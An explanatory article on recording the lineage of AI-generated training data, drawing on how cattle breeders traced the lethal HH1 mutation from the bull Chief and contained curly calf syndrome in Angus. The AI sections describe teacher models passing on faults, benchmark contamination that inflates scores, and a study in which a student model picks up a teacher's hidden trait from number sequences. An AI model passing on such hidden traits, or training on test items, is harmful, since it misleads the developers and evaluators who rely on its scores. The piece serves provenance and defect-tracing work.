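# Recording which AI models generated which training data, and what livestock breeding teaches about containing inherited defects

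## What is synthetic training data, and what would a record of its lineage contain?

Synthetic training data is training data that a model wrote, rewrote or labelled, in whole or in part. Examples include a maths problem that a language model composed and solved, a web page that a model paraphrased, and a human-written essay with a quality score from a model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, at first learned almost entirely from text written by people. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data a standard component of training. They attribute the shift to developers having already gathered most of the web that they can crawl.

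A model that learns from another model's output can pick up its faults along with its skills, and when many developers use the same source, one fault can reach all their models. Cattle and horse breeders faced a similar problem decades ago. A few popular sires left so many descendants that hidden genetic defects spread through whole breeds, and the organisations that keep breeding records had to learn to trace and contain those defects.

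### How models enter the making of other models

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, it learns from a smaller set of worked examples and feedback. Both stages adjust the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs, and both now use material generated by other models.

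Some models write training data from scratch. *EngGPT2* (2026) records that NVIDIA, a chip maker that also publishes models and datasets, used Qwen3 and DeepSeek models to generate science questions with step-by-step solutions for a training set, and that the developers of a later model then trained on that set. This lineage matters legally because anyone who distributes a model trained on the set takes on requirements from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

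Rewriting happens on a larger scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents, for instance by turning a page into questions and answers. The largest Trinity model was trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. Niklaus and colleagues found little or no benefit from using generators larger than about a billion parameters. They produced a public dataset of 486 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so even a small model can leave its quirks in a very large amount of text.

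A model can also shape a dataset by rating text it didn't write. In the same experiments, Niklaus and colleagues sorted web pages written by people by an educational score from 0 to 5, and treated only pages scoring 4 or 5 as high quality. The scores derive from judgements by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta.

Models also grade the outputs used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. The score often comes from a reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how reward models can also filter synthetic data automatically. Developers often combine generation and grading in pipelines where "models both propose and evaluate data" (*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, 2026). NVIDIA released the reward model used for *Nemotron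 3 Ultra* (2026) for download, along with several synthetic datasets, so other developers can use the same grader.

Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced the documented ancestry of four openly described releases. They verified 350 links that ran through operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or transforming it, and only 28 in which one model's weights became the starting point for another. A lineage record that follows weights alone would miss most of these links.

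### Teachers, students and the lineage graph

A teacher model is one whose outputs a developer uses to train another model, the student. Distillation is training of this kind with the aim that the student acquire the teacher's abilities or behaviour. In its plainest form the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, also set out the older and richer form, in which the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If c is the text so far, q(a | c) the teacher's probability for token a, and π(a | c) the student's, training reduces the quantity

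L(c) = −Σₐ q(a | c) log π(a | c),

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" at 0.7 and "Sydney" at 0.3. Its most likely answer is correct, yet the student learns the 0.3 as well.

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the answer and the teacher model supplies its own probabilities at each step. This need not produce a file of teacher-written text, so a record that lists only datasets would omit the teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using this method to merge more than ten specialised teachers into one student. Distillation is also used in pretraining, as with the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which were distilled from a larger related model over a trillion tokens.

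A base model is the trained model whose weights a developer starts from before further training. It need not be the teacher. In an invented example, a company builds a model named Mentor on a base model named Root and publishes Mentor. One laboratory has Mentor write a set of maths problems with solutions, and another has it rewrite encyclopedia pages in plainer language. Three developers then train students on the results.

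| Student | Base model | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Root | maths problems |
| B | unrelated to Root | maths problems and rewritten pages |
| C | unrelated to Root | rewritten pages |

The lineage of a model or dataset is the record of the models and datasets it came from and the steps that produced it from them. A lineage graph shows this record as a network, with models and datasets as nodes and a directed link from each source to anything made from it. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) defines data lineage with only datasets as nodes. That would leave out Mentor, which is a model, so the graph here includes models too. Every student then leads back to Mentor in two steps, including C, whose developer may know the encyclopedia set only as a download from somebody else.

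### Three kinds of inherited defect

An inherited defect is an unwanted property that a model or dataset acquires from something upstream of it. Mentor could pass on three different kinds.

The teacher model might treat 1900 as a leap year. Some of its maths solutions would then contain wrong day counts, which a careful reader or a calendar program could find. Bias can also be visible in the content, though often only across many examples. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Data Trail* that biases can spread from teacher to student, along with proprietary text that the teacher took in by accident.

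Or Mentor might reproduce questions from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models. Every question and answer could be correct, but a student that has practised on the test gets a score that overstates its ability, and nobody will notice without comparing the dataset with the benchmark. Li and colleagues found that a training set named Caco-1.3M contains 37.95% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark. The makers of Caco-1.3M had not explicitly included Omni-Math. The problems came in through contaminated upstream datasets.

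The third possibility is a behavioural trait with no visible trace in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a student can acquire a teacher's preference for owls from number sequences, provided the two have the same or behaviourally matched base models. In the invented case, only student A meets that condition. Inspecting the maths problems would reveal nothing, so a developer would need the lineage to know to test A.

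### What the record would have to hold

A lineage record needs more than "Contains data from Mentor". Chang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* that it must preserve an unbroken path from the source material to the generated item, then to the dataset version, the training run and the observed behaviour. They give a small proof of why the links in this path need types. Two histories can end in the same stored item. Either the source named on the item produced it, or a different source did and someone attached the name afterwards. No later analysis can tell these histories apart unless the record includes which source the item was generated from.

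Their list of minimum contents, applied to Mentor's maths set, looks roughly like this:

| Entry | In the invented case | Question it answers after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Item identity | a hash, meaning a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does | Is this copy the same item? |
| Source and selection rule | the textbook exercise behind each problem, and why the laboratory chose it | Was the fault already in the source? |
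| Generator, prompt and code versions | Mentor's dated release, the exact prompt and settings, the script | Which items came from the faulty release? |
| Filter status | the item before and after each check | Did a check miss it, or did someone keep a rejected item? |
| Dataset version | a fixed list of the items in version 2 | Which downloads contain it? |
| Training run | the run in which A used version 2 | Which weights need testing? |
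| Outputs | A's test answers, tied to that run | Does the fault appear in behaviour? |

Dates and versions are easy to leave out of a lineage record. Chang and Zhu audited a company pipeline that produced synthetic Japanese speech about handovers between care workers, examining 113 recordings that totaled about an hour and a half. They could match every recording to its transcript and link dataset versions to training runs. They could not trace items exactly to their generators, because the records listed the generating models without dated versions and one checking prompt had no version. This is one small case, but other product names also cover several successive models. Even a complete record would only show where a defect could have come from. Confirming the source requires an experiment, such as retraining without the suspect items.

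### The genetics behind the comparison

An animal has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A gene variant is a particular version of a gene, and each parent passes on one of its two copies at random. A dominant variant has its effect when a single copy is present. A recessive variant needs two. A carrier is an animal with one copy of a recessive harmful variant: it is healthy, and each of its offspring has an even chance of receiving the variant. Write N for the normal version and n for the harmful one, and mate two carriers:

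| | Mother passes N | Mother passes n |
|---|---|---|
| **Father passes N** | NN: healthy, not a carrier | Nn: healthy carrier |
| **Father passes n** | Nn: healthy carrier | nn: affected |

Each cell has probability ½ × ½, so on average one offspring in four is affected and two in four are carriers. If only one parent is a carrier, no offspring are affected, but on average half carry the variant.

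This is why a recessive defect can spread unnoticed. If the harmful version makes up a share q of all copies of the gene in a randomly mating herd, q² of the animals are affected and 2q(1 − q) are carriers. At q = 1%, a herd of 10,000 would have about one affected animal and 198 healthy carriers. A dominant defect usually shows in the sire or his first calves, but a bull carrying a recessive defect looks healthy, and so do all his calves by non-carrier cows. Affected calves start to appear when his descendants mate with one another, by which time breeders may have used him for years. The Holstein bull Chief spread a lethal variant this way for decades.

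Artificial insemination, in which breeders impregnate cows with collected and usually frozen semen, lets one bull sire thousands of calves across many countries, some of them after his death. Breeders can trace this spread through pedigrees, which record each animal's ancestors, and through breed registries, the organisations that record parentage and set the conditions for entry in a breed's books. Geneticists also use haplotypes, which are sets of neighbouring variants on one chromosome that tend to pass from parent to offspring together. A haplotype can indicate a harmful variant before anyone has found the variant itself.

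### How far the two cases are alike

In the comparison, a heavily used teacher model corresponds to the popular sire. If the comparison holds, the registries' methods should have workable counterparts for models: recorded ancestry, tests for known defects, and a recall. A recall means finding everything derived from a source found to be defective, notifying the people responsible for it, and testing and correcting it.

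*PhyloLM* (2024) compares language models using a formula for the genetic distance between populations. It treats prompts as genes and the tokens that complete them as gene variants. The result is a fingerprint, a measurement of a model's weights or behaviour that serves as evidence of its ancestry.

The largest such effort is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing them. The study treated each model's metadata (its licence, languages, task and similar tags) as its DNA and measured how much it overlapped between relatives. Members of a family resembled one another more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would produce the reverse, so the changes must tend in shared directions.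 Laufer and colleagues found several such trends. Licences become more permissive, and a derived model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, which makes it harder to trace ancestry from documents.

The study uses a set of labels as each model's DNA, but two models with matching labels can behave quite differently. Some of the similarity between siblings may come from the software that fills in the labels. The family trees also link two models only when one reuses the other's weights and developers logged the connection. In the invented example, the trees would connect Root, Mentor and student A, and show B and C as unrelated.

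A calf gets half its genes from each of two parents, whereas a model can have ten or more teachers, in whatever proportions its developer chooses. Machine learning has no equivalent of the one-in-four rule, so researchers have to find out by experiment how much of a defect passes on. Datasets are also easier to copy than cattle are to breed. Even frozen semen runs out, and every calf needs a cow and nine months, but people can copy a dataset without limit at almost no cost, cut it up, mix it with others and publish it again under a new name.

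The remaining difference favours developers, because they can retrain a student model on corrected data, while a carrier cow is a carrier for life and her owner can only choose her matings carefully. Retraining does not fix copies of the old weights that people have already downloaded.

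## How did one bull spread a lethal mutation unnoticed for decades?

Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief was a Holstein bull born in 1962. Holsteins are the main dairy breed in the United States, and breeders used Chief and his sons heavily through artificial insemination because their daughters gave so much milk. *How a ‘Nonsense’ Genetic Mutation from a Bull Born in 1962*, a news article by Howard from the University of California, Davis, reports that Chief had 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and more than 2 million great-granddaughters. Three of his sons together sired over 100,000 daughters. Chief's chromosomes account for almost 14% of the genome of US Holsteins, slightly more than the 12.5% that a cow inherits on average from each great-grandparent.

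Chief also had one copy of a variant that kills any embryo with two copies. Nobody knew this until 2011.

### Why nobody noticed

Of the three sons, Walkway Chief Mark and Milu Betty Ivanhoe Chief inherited the variant and S-W-D Valiant did not. The carriers were as healthy as their father. An embryo could get two copies only if its sire and dam both descended from Chief, and his descendants were not often mated with each other until about 1980.

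Even then, each farm lost few pregnancies to the mutation. In the 1980s and 1990s, slightly more than 8% of US Holsteins were carriers. With random mating, the chance that both parents are carriers and both pass on the variant is 0.08 × 0.08 × ¼, or 1 in 625. A farmer with 100 cows would lose a pregnancy to it about once every six years. Usually the only sign would be a cow that needed inseminating again, which is routine. Around 2011, about 69% of inseminations of US Holstein cows failed for any reason.

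Geneticists suspected that such defects existed. VanRaden and Miller (2006), in *Effects of Nonadditive Genetic Interactions, Inbreeding, and Recessive Defects*, searched 1.7 million insemination records for pairs of bulls whose descendants did unusually badly together. They found that the insemination success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 10% of extra inbreeding in the embryo. Hidden defects in more than 20% of animals could explain this effect, but they couldn't identify any individual defect. Most pairs of bulls had only a handful of matings, and farmers do not report early losses because, as VanRaden and Miller put it, these "leave no visible evidence".

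They also measured fertility too early to see the full effect of Chief's variant, though they could not have known it. They counted an insemination as successful if the cow had not returned for another within 70 days. Later data showed that embryos with two copies of the variant die throughout gestation, and only about a third of the drop in fertility is visible by day 60.

### The haplotype that never appeared twice

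By 2011 breeders were sending in DNA from tens of thousands of animals to predict how good the animals' offspring would be. The usual test read about 54,000 markers, which are positions where DNA commonly differs between cattle. Geneticists at the US Department of Agriculture also used these data to look for genetic patterns that were expected but missing.

They divided the genome into stretches of up to 75 markers and looked at the common haplotypes in each. If a share c of animals has one copy of a haplotype, its share q of all copies is about c/2, and the q² rule for random mating gives, among N animals,

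expected double copies = N × (c/2)² = N × c²/4.

One haplotype on chromosome 5 had a carrier rate of 4.5% among 58,453 Holsteins. The formula gives 58,453 × 0.045² ÷ 4, or about 30 animals with two copies, but there were none. A harmless haplotype would produce that result by chance less than once in a trillion times. Cattle do not mate at random, so the geneticists also calculated the expected number from the recorded matings. They got 23, so chance is still a very unlikely explanation.

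They needed such long odds because they were testing thousands of haplotypes, and some were bound to lack double copies by chance. Across three breeds they found eleven candidates, each with at least seven double copies expected and none observed. They then checked these against insemination records, including almost 15 million from Holsteins. Only five reduced fertility by close to the amount expected of a lethal variant. The others may have come from chance, errors in the map of markers, or defects that kill after birth. So a lack of double copies is a reason to investigate a haplotype, but does not by itself prove that it is lethal.

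The haplotype on chromosome 5, now called HH1 for Holstein haplotype 1, passed this second test. The records covered 24,555 matings in which the bull and the cow's father were both carriers. Such a cow has an even chance of being a carrier, so one embryo in eight should have two copies. If all of those embryos died, the normal success rate of 31% would fall by 31 ÷ 8, or 3.9 percentage points. The observed fall was 3.1 points, with a standard error of 0.3. It was expected to be somewhat smaller than 3.9 because the statistical model also adjusted for inbreeding and for the individual bulls, which absorbed part of the effect.

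The method requires a reliable prediction of how many double copies a healthy population would contain, but it does not require dead embryos or reports from farmers. Language models have no fixed rule of inheritance from which to make such a prediction, so this part of the cattle method has no direct counterpart for them.

### From Chief to the mutation

Researchers used pedigrees and DNA from old bulls, much of it from stored semen, to trace the mutation back to one bull. *Reporting of Haplotypes with Recessive Effects on Fertility* (VanRaden, Null and colleagues, 2011) names Chief as the earliest known carrier of HH1. The mutation may have first arisen in him or in an ancestor whose DNA nobody had tested. Researchers could trace it only because somebody had kept samples for decades. The equivalent for AI would be to keep the weights of retired teacher models available for testing.

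HH1 was still a stretch of about 7 million DNA letters, and the mutation could have been anywhere in it. Paired chromosomes exchange pieces when sperm and eggs form, so parents sometimes pass on only part of a haplotype. If a living cow has all of HH1 from one parent and only its left-hand third from the other, she has two copies of everything in that third, so the lethal mutation must lie elsewhere in HH1. VanRaden and colleagues found eight healthy animals with one whole and one partial copy, which narrowed the search from 75 markers to 39.

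Harris Lewin, Heather Adams and their colleagues had sequenced Chief and his son Mark in 2009, while looking for signs of what breeders had selected for. According to Howard, the government geneticists approached them in 2011, and the team had a candidate in less than 24 hours.

Chief's DNA had more than 1,500 variants in the narrowed region. Only three were in the parts of genes that code for protein, and two of those left the protein unchanged. The third was in APAF1, a gene involved in controlled cell death, a process an embryo needs to develop its nervous system. A single changed letter puts a stop signal in the middle of the gene, and the resulting protein lacks 670 of its 1,248 amino acids. Sequences from three of Chief's sons fitted this explanation, with Mark and Ivanhoe Chief each having one copy of the mutation and Valiant having none. Researchers already knew that disabling both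 copies of the same gene in mice usually kills the foetus.

The team then tested 758 animals from a DNA archive. The 497 that carried all of HH1, or the relevant part of it, each had exactly one copy of the mutation, and the others had none. One neighbouring variant matched HH1 almost as well, but it also appeared in some animals without HH1 and lies in a part of a gene that does not code for protein.

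### Does the missing group stay missing?

If the mutation really kills embryos, double copies should go on being absent as more animals are tested. Routine commercial testing soon gave results for 246,773 Holsteins, of which 5,299 were carriers. The same formula can be written in terms of the number of carriers:

5,299² ÷ (4 × 246,773) ≈ 28.

No animal had two copies of HH1. This is slightly weakened as evidence because US breeders had been receiving HH1 results since August 2011, and some would have avoided mating carriers to each other. But they would have had to prevent about nine in ten such matings for a count of zero to be unsurprising. Breeders could not have avoided these matings deliberately in the original sample of 58,453, because nobody knew of HH1 when those animals were bred.

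A separate table of genetic test results from the Finnish breeding organisation Faba, *Tilasto tautigeenituloksista roduittain* (2025), lists 4,308 HH1 carriers among 129,569 tested Holsteins. About 36 animals with two copies would be expected, but again there are none.

The same table shows that the formula works when affected animals survive. BLIRD (bovine lymphocyte intestinal retention defect) is a recessive disorder that shortens lives, but many animals with two copies of the variant survive, so *Inheritance of bovine lymphocyte intestinal retention defect disorder affects Holstein production performance* (2025) could compare their survival and performance. Faba records 3,736 carriers and 59 affected animals among 54,126 tested. The variant's frequency implies about 69 affected animals, which is reasonably close to the recorded number.

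Some animals appear to have survived with two copies of HH1. A US database from August 2015 listed 18 among 877,591 animals, where about 250 would be expected. All 18 results came from cheaper tests with fewer markers, and the most likely explanation is misread DNA. OMIA's *Haplotype with homozygous deficiency HH1, APAF1-related in Bos taurus (taurine cattle)*, an entry in a catalogue of inherited animal traits, cites a 2023 report of a severely malformed Holstein foetus with two copies of the mutation, which fits the theory that such animals die before birth.

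### What the mutation cost, and what Chief was worth

Nobody had counted the lost pregnancies, so Lewin's team estimated them from the size of the world's Holstein population and an average carrier rate of 4.5%. At that rate, the probability that a random parent passes on the variant is 0.045 × ½, or 0.0225.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an embryo has two copies | 0.0225 × 0.0225 | 0.000506 |
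| Pregnancies lost each year | 30 million cows × 0.000506 | about 15,000 |
| Pregnancies lost in 35 years | 15,000 × 35 | 525,000 |
| Cost at $800 each | 525,000 × $800 | $420 million |

The carrier rate affects the estimate most because the calculation squares it. The team used one rate for every country and year, although the US rate was above 8% in the 1980s and 1990s and about 3% in 2010. The yearly loss would be 48,000 pregnancies at 8% and 6,750 at 3%. Twenty years at 8% and fifteen at 3% would total about 1.06 million, twice the published estimate. Other countries may not have followed the American pattern, so the true number could also be lower.

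The calculation also treats mating as random and assumes one pregnancy per cow per year. It values each loss at about $800, the cost to a farmer of a loss in mid-pregnancy, but some of these embryos die within two months, when a loss costs much less. US government geneticists have used an average of $200 per lost pregnancy, which would reduce the total to $105 million. Farmers normally inseminate the cow again, so the 525,000 lost pregnancies led to a smaller drop in the number of calves. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude, with hundreds of thousands of pregnancies lost, perhaps a million, at a cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

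The same researchers put the value of the extra milk from Chief's genes at $30 billion. They multiplied his 14.3% genetic contribution by 2 extra litres a day, $0.33 a litre, 305 milking days a year, 35 years and 30 million cows:

0.143 × 2 × $0.33 × 305 × 35 × 30,000,000 ≈ $30 billion.

This estimate is probably too high. It includes milk sales but doesn't subtract the cost of feed. It also compares Chief with an average bull of 1962, although without him breeders would have used another very good bull. But the estimated benefit is about 70 times the estimated loss, so even a tenth of it, $3 billion, would still be several times the loss.

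So even if breeders had known all about the mutation, they would have had little reason to discard Chief's whole line. They needed to separate one bad variant from many good ones. This was possible, since Valiant had more than 36,000 daughters and could not pass on HH1. The damage occurred because almost all breeders used a bull with a defect they couldn't detect. The same could happen in AI if many developers rely on the same few teacher models.

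### The fall in carriers

The share of US Holsteins carrying HH1 fell from above 8% in the 1980s and 1990s to 2% in 2015. The rate had already dropped to about 3% by 2010, before HH1 was identified, so testing doesn't explain most of the decline. Breeders had started selecting for cows that became pregnant easily, which probably removed many carriers even though no one knew why their families were less fertile.

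The carrier rate kept falling once test results were available. *Evidence of selection against recessive defects* (Norman, Null and VanRaden, 2022) gives rates of 4.3% for 2011 and 1.0% for 2021. The 2011 figure is higher than the 3% for 2010, but the two may not be strictly comparable because some counts include partial copies of the haplotype and others do not. Farmers kept buying semen from carrier bulls, but breeders often passed over sons that tested positive. Lactanet's *Trends in Haplotypes and Genetic Recessives* reports a rate below 2% among Holsteins born in Canada between 2020 and 2023. Breed registries' rules for labelling carriers also contributed to the decline.

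A fall like this isn't automatic. HH5, another lethal Holstein haplotype, rose from 4.2% to 6.3% over the same decade, according to Norman and colleagues. In Canada it has only recently begun to decline.

### Testing for markers and testing for the mutation

The first HH1 results that breeders received in 2011 came from a marker test, which checked whether an animal had the pattern of neighbouring DNA that Chief had passed on with the mutation. This let breeders act before the mutation was public, but a marker test becomes less reliable over time.

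The reason is that chromosomes exchange pieces, which breaks up a stretch as long as HH1 in roughly 7% of transmissions from parent to offspring. After 14 generations, only about 36% of copies would still be whole, and some newborn calves are already more than 14 generations from Chief. In the 2011 data, VanRaden and colleagues found the complete haplotype in 3.24% of Holsteins, and in 4.18% when they included recognised partial copies. More than a fifth of the suspected carriers had only part of the haplotype. In 51 animals, the break fell inside the region where the mutation had to be, and the markers could not show which side of the break the mutation was on. The policy was to report such animals as non-carriers, so some carriers would have been missed.

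Cheaper tests made this worse. When VanRaden and colleagues reduced the data to the 2,900 markers on a low-cost chip and filled in the rest by statistical inference, they missed 32 of 500 HH1 carriers and wrongly flagged 2 of 500 non-carriers.

A test for the mutation detects the faulty DNA letter in APAF1 directly. It doesn't rely on a nearby marker that recombination could separate from the mutation, so it works as well on a descendant twenty generations away as on Chief's own calves. It can also identify a carrier without a pedigree.

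Markers can also raise false alarms. *New mutation within a common haplotype is associated with calf muscle weakness* (2024) reports on calves that cannot stand. Its data on 5.6 million Holsteins showed that the suspect haplotype was common and went back to 1952, but the harmful mutation within it was newer. Many animals had the haplotype without the mutation, and a marker test could not easily tell them from carriers. Holstein Association USA (2024), the US breed registry, gave this as the reason the early tests had low accuracy.

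Like a genetic marker, an AI model's lineage can indicate a possible inherited fault but can't confirm it. A student of a faulty teacher model may have learned only from outputs unaffected by the fault, or from data the teacher generated before the fault appeared.

Laboratories soon offered a test for the mutation linked to muscle weakness, but the test did not show which animals would fall ill. Holstein Association USA reported that several cows and two bulls had two copies of the mutation and showed little sign of weakness. Breeders still had to observe the animals to learn how often the mutation did harm.

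## How did breed registries contain defects once they were found?

To remove a mutation from a breed, somebody has to decide which animals need a DNA test, who sees the results and whether carriers may go on breeding. For pedigree cattle and horses, breed registries make many of these decisions, because they can refuse to register a calf or foal. The American Angus Association used that power within months against a lethal recessive defect in 2008. When a dominant defect appeared in a line of prize-winning horses, the American Quarter Horse Association (AQHA) did not ban the registration of any affected foals until 15 years after the first genetic test.

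### Tracing curly calf syndrome

Curly calf syndrome, or arthrogryposis multiplex (AM), is a defect found in Angus, a breed of beef cattle. Affected calves are born dead, small and thin, with twisted spines and rigid legs. David Steffen, a veterinary scientist at the University of Nebraska, received the first American report in 2002 and the next in 2006, according to OMIA's *Arthrogryposis multiplex congenita, AGRN-related in Bos taurus (taurine cattle)*. The breed association began receiving reports in March 2007, as Hammack (2008) noted in *Beef Cattle Browsing*.

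One deformed calf was weak evidence of a genetic defect because viruses can cause some of the same deformities, as Van Eenennaam (2009) explained in *Curly Calf Syndrome (Arthrogryposis Multiplex) Test Available*. An Australian vet wrote on the case-report website Flock and Herd that, once two viruses were ruled out, they investigated such calves reluctantly and kept going because a breeder with mounting losses persisted.

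In late August 2008 Steffen told the American Angus Association that he needed pedigrees and DNA from affected calves. On 5 September the association posted a description of the calves and asked breeders to report any they had seen. By 15 September it had 48 reports, each listing the calf's recorded sire and dam. Two days later it announced in *Important Update on the Status of Curly Calf Syndrome* (2008) that 47 of the 48 calves had the bull GAR Precision 1680 on both sides of their pedigrees.

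Breeders had used Precision heavily for the quality of his descendants' meat, so many healthy calves also descended from him through both parents. The association didn't report what share did. Even if it was as high as 80%, 47 or more of the 48 affected calves would fit the pattern by chance only about 3 times in 10,000, assuming they were independent cases. A recessive defect would also produce this pattern, since an affected calf needs a copy of the defective gene from each parent.

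Jonathan Beever, a geneticist at the University of Illinois, had a preliminary test by late October. The mutation deletes 23,363 DNA letters, including one whole gene and parts of the neighbouring genes.

Van Eenennaam reported in February 2009 that the deletion appeared to go back beyond Precision to Precision's maternal grandsire, Rito 9J9 of B156 7T26. The association had warned the previous September that Precision's ancestors might be carriers. The correction mattered because Rito 9J9 appeared in many pedigrees, and his descendants could have inherited the deletion through ancestors other than Precision. Someone tracing a fault in AI models could likewise stop too early, at the first teacher model that all the faulty students share.

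### Warnings before there was a validated test

The association did not wait for a finished test before it told breeders what it knew or how it planned to treat carriers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2008 | The association asks for reports of abnormal calves |
| 17 September | It publishes the link to Precision and asks for blood and tissue samples |
| 2 October | Its board adopts guidelines on registering carriers |
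| 3 November | It publishes preliminary test results for bulls whose semen is on sale |
| 15 November | The board adopts a formal policy on AM and new rules on genetic defects |
| 1 January 2009 | Approved laboratories begin offering the test |

The results of 3 November came from semen samples that Beever had requested from artificial insemination companies, covering bulls with and without the suspect ancestry. Five companies then asked the American Angus Association to publish what he found. The association did so in its *Interim Update* (2008), with a warning in capital letters that it did not vouch for the results. It also left every animal's certificate unchanged until an approved laboratory could report results from a validated test. This gave breeders an early warning when choosing semen, without giving any animal an official status based on a test that might prove wrong.

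According to the American Angus Association's *Update* (2008), the board voted unanimously on 15 November to bar affected animals, but not carriers, from registration and to repeal a rule about exhibiting carriers at shows. Owners must now report any unusual abnormality in a registered animal or its offspring. They have less reason to hide a dead calf if its parents will keep their registration after the report.

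The test cost between $20 and $29 at the four laboratories Van Eenennaam compared in February 2009. Some of the laboratories could run it on DNA kept from earlier parentage checks, so the owner did not have to collect a new sample.

### Status codes and clearance by pedigree

The association adds a code to an animal's registration to show its status. An American Angus Association fact sheet defines three:

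| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AMC | A test found the deletion: the animal is a carrier |
| AMF | A test found no deletion: the animal is free of AM |
| AMP | Potential carrier: the animal descends from a confirmed carrier, with no tested-free ancestor in between |

The definition of AMP allows breeders to clear animals without testing them. Suppose a young bull's only carrier ancestor is his mother's father. If his mother tests free, she did not inherit the deletion and can't have passed it on, so the bull needs no test, and his descendants need none unless they have another carrier ancestor. If his father's side also has a carrier, his mother's result is not enough to clear him. One test on an old cow can clear dozens of her descendants. The association offers members a tool that finds the animal in their herd with the most descendants, which is the best one to test first.

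Angus Australia, the Australian registry, goes further and publishes a probability for untested animals. Its example, NH25%, means a 25% chance of carrying neuropathic hydrocephalus (NH), another lethal defect. An animal would have this score if it had one carrier grandparent, an untested parent on that side and no carriers on the other, because the variant has an even chance of being passed on at each of two steps (½ × ½ = ¼).

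Clearing an animal by its pedigree fails if the pedigree is wrong. Angus Australia doesn't guarantee the status of untested animals that it lists as free of a defect. If a test result conflicts with the recorded pedigree, and Angus Australia investigates but can't find the error, it marks the result with an asterisk. The American Angus Association checks parentage with DNA. It requires a bull used for artificial insemination to have DNA parentage markers and a full set of defect tests on file (American Angus Association, 2025).

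The checks matter most for a defect that has no DNA test, because an affected calf is then the only proof that its parents are carriers. The American Angus Association's *Breeder's Reference Guide* (2024) requires the association to verify the calf's parentage before it labels the parents as carriers, and gives their owner 14 days to contest the finding. Once the finding is final, the association publishes the parents' names and registration numbers and marks them as carriers on every pedigree in which they appear.

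It publishes AM test results in the same way, for animals free of the defect as well as carriers. Anyone considering a bull can look him up online, so a buyer doesn't have to rely on the seller's word.

### How the registration rules changed

The American Angus Association restricted which of a carrier's calves could enter the herd book and revised those restrictions twice, but it never cancelled the registration of an existing carrier. The first column below follows its *Guidelines Relating to the Registration Status of Potential and Known Carriers*, which the board adopted in October 2008. *Managing the AM (Curly Calf) Genetic Defect* (Rumph and Buskirk, 2009) reports that the November policy kept the same cut-off for carrier calves.

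| Animal | October 2008 | From 12 June 2009 | From 13 September 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier already registered | Stays registered | Stays registered | Stays registered |
| Daughter of a carrier | Needs a test; if born after 2009, must be free | Needs a test; if born after 2011, must be free | Needs a test; eligible whatever the result |
| Son of a carrier | Needs a test; if born after 2009, must be free | Needs a test; if born after 2009, must be free | Needs a test and must be free |
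| Calf by artificial insemination from a listed carrier | Ineligible if conceived more than 60 days after the listing | Same, but only if the breeder does not own the bull | Same as 2009 |

In its revised policy, the American Angus Association (2009) exempted steers because castrated males cannot pass on defects. It refused to register clones of carriers or of untested animals with suspect ancestry. The 2012 version, set out in the association's *Policy Regarding Specific Genetic Conditions and Genetic Factors* (2024), extended compulsory testing from carriers' own calves to every potential carrier, however distant its carrier ancestor.

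The rules for heifers (young females) loosened, while those for bulls stayed strict. The association's president, King (2009), told members that the first change followed hundreds of conversations, letters and emails. There is also a genetic case for loosening only the heifer rules. If every bull is free of the deletion, no calf can inherit two copies, and the share of carriers halves each generation as long as carrier cows calve as often as the others. A herd in which 20% of cows were carriers would have 10% in the next generation and 5% in the one after, without anyone culling a cow. The ban on carrier sons could therefore end the deaths in registered herds once the older carrier bulls had gone, although some cows would still be carriers for several generations.

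The 60-day limit stopped anyone from continuing to sell a carrier bull's semen to other herds to produce registered calves, which was the fastest way for a defect to spread. A breeder could still use his own carrier bull.

### Keeping carriers or culling them

A calf with one parent free of the deletion cannot have AM, so an owner can safely keep a carrier cow by controlling her matings and what happens to her calves. The American Angus Association's *Arthrogryposis Multiplex Questions and Answers* (2008) listed several options. The owner can test the calves and breed only from the free ones, or sell them all for beef. A carrier cow can also act as a surrogate for another cow's embryo, since she contributes no genes to it. If she is an outstanding animal, her owner can preserve half of her genes without the deletion by breeding from a free daughter.

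Earlier breeders had no such choice. In 2008, the association told its members that their predecessors had to abandon entire lines of cattle when dwarfism appeared in the 1950s. Bill Bowman, the association's chief operating officer, told Ozarks Farm & Neighbor that breeders also purged a line in the 1970s because it carried mulefoot, a defect in which the two toes fuse. According to Angus Australia's *Genetic Conditions in Angus*, the alternative to eradicating relatives was extensive progeny testing, in which breeders judge an animal by its calves.

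Most of the animals lost in such a purge would not have been carriers. If a carrier's descendants mate only with non-carriers, half of its offspring are carriers, as are a quarter of the next generation, an eighth of the third and a sixteenth of the fourth. Culling the whole fourth generation would kill 15 non-carriers for every carrier.

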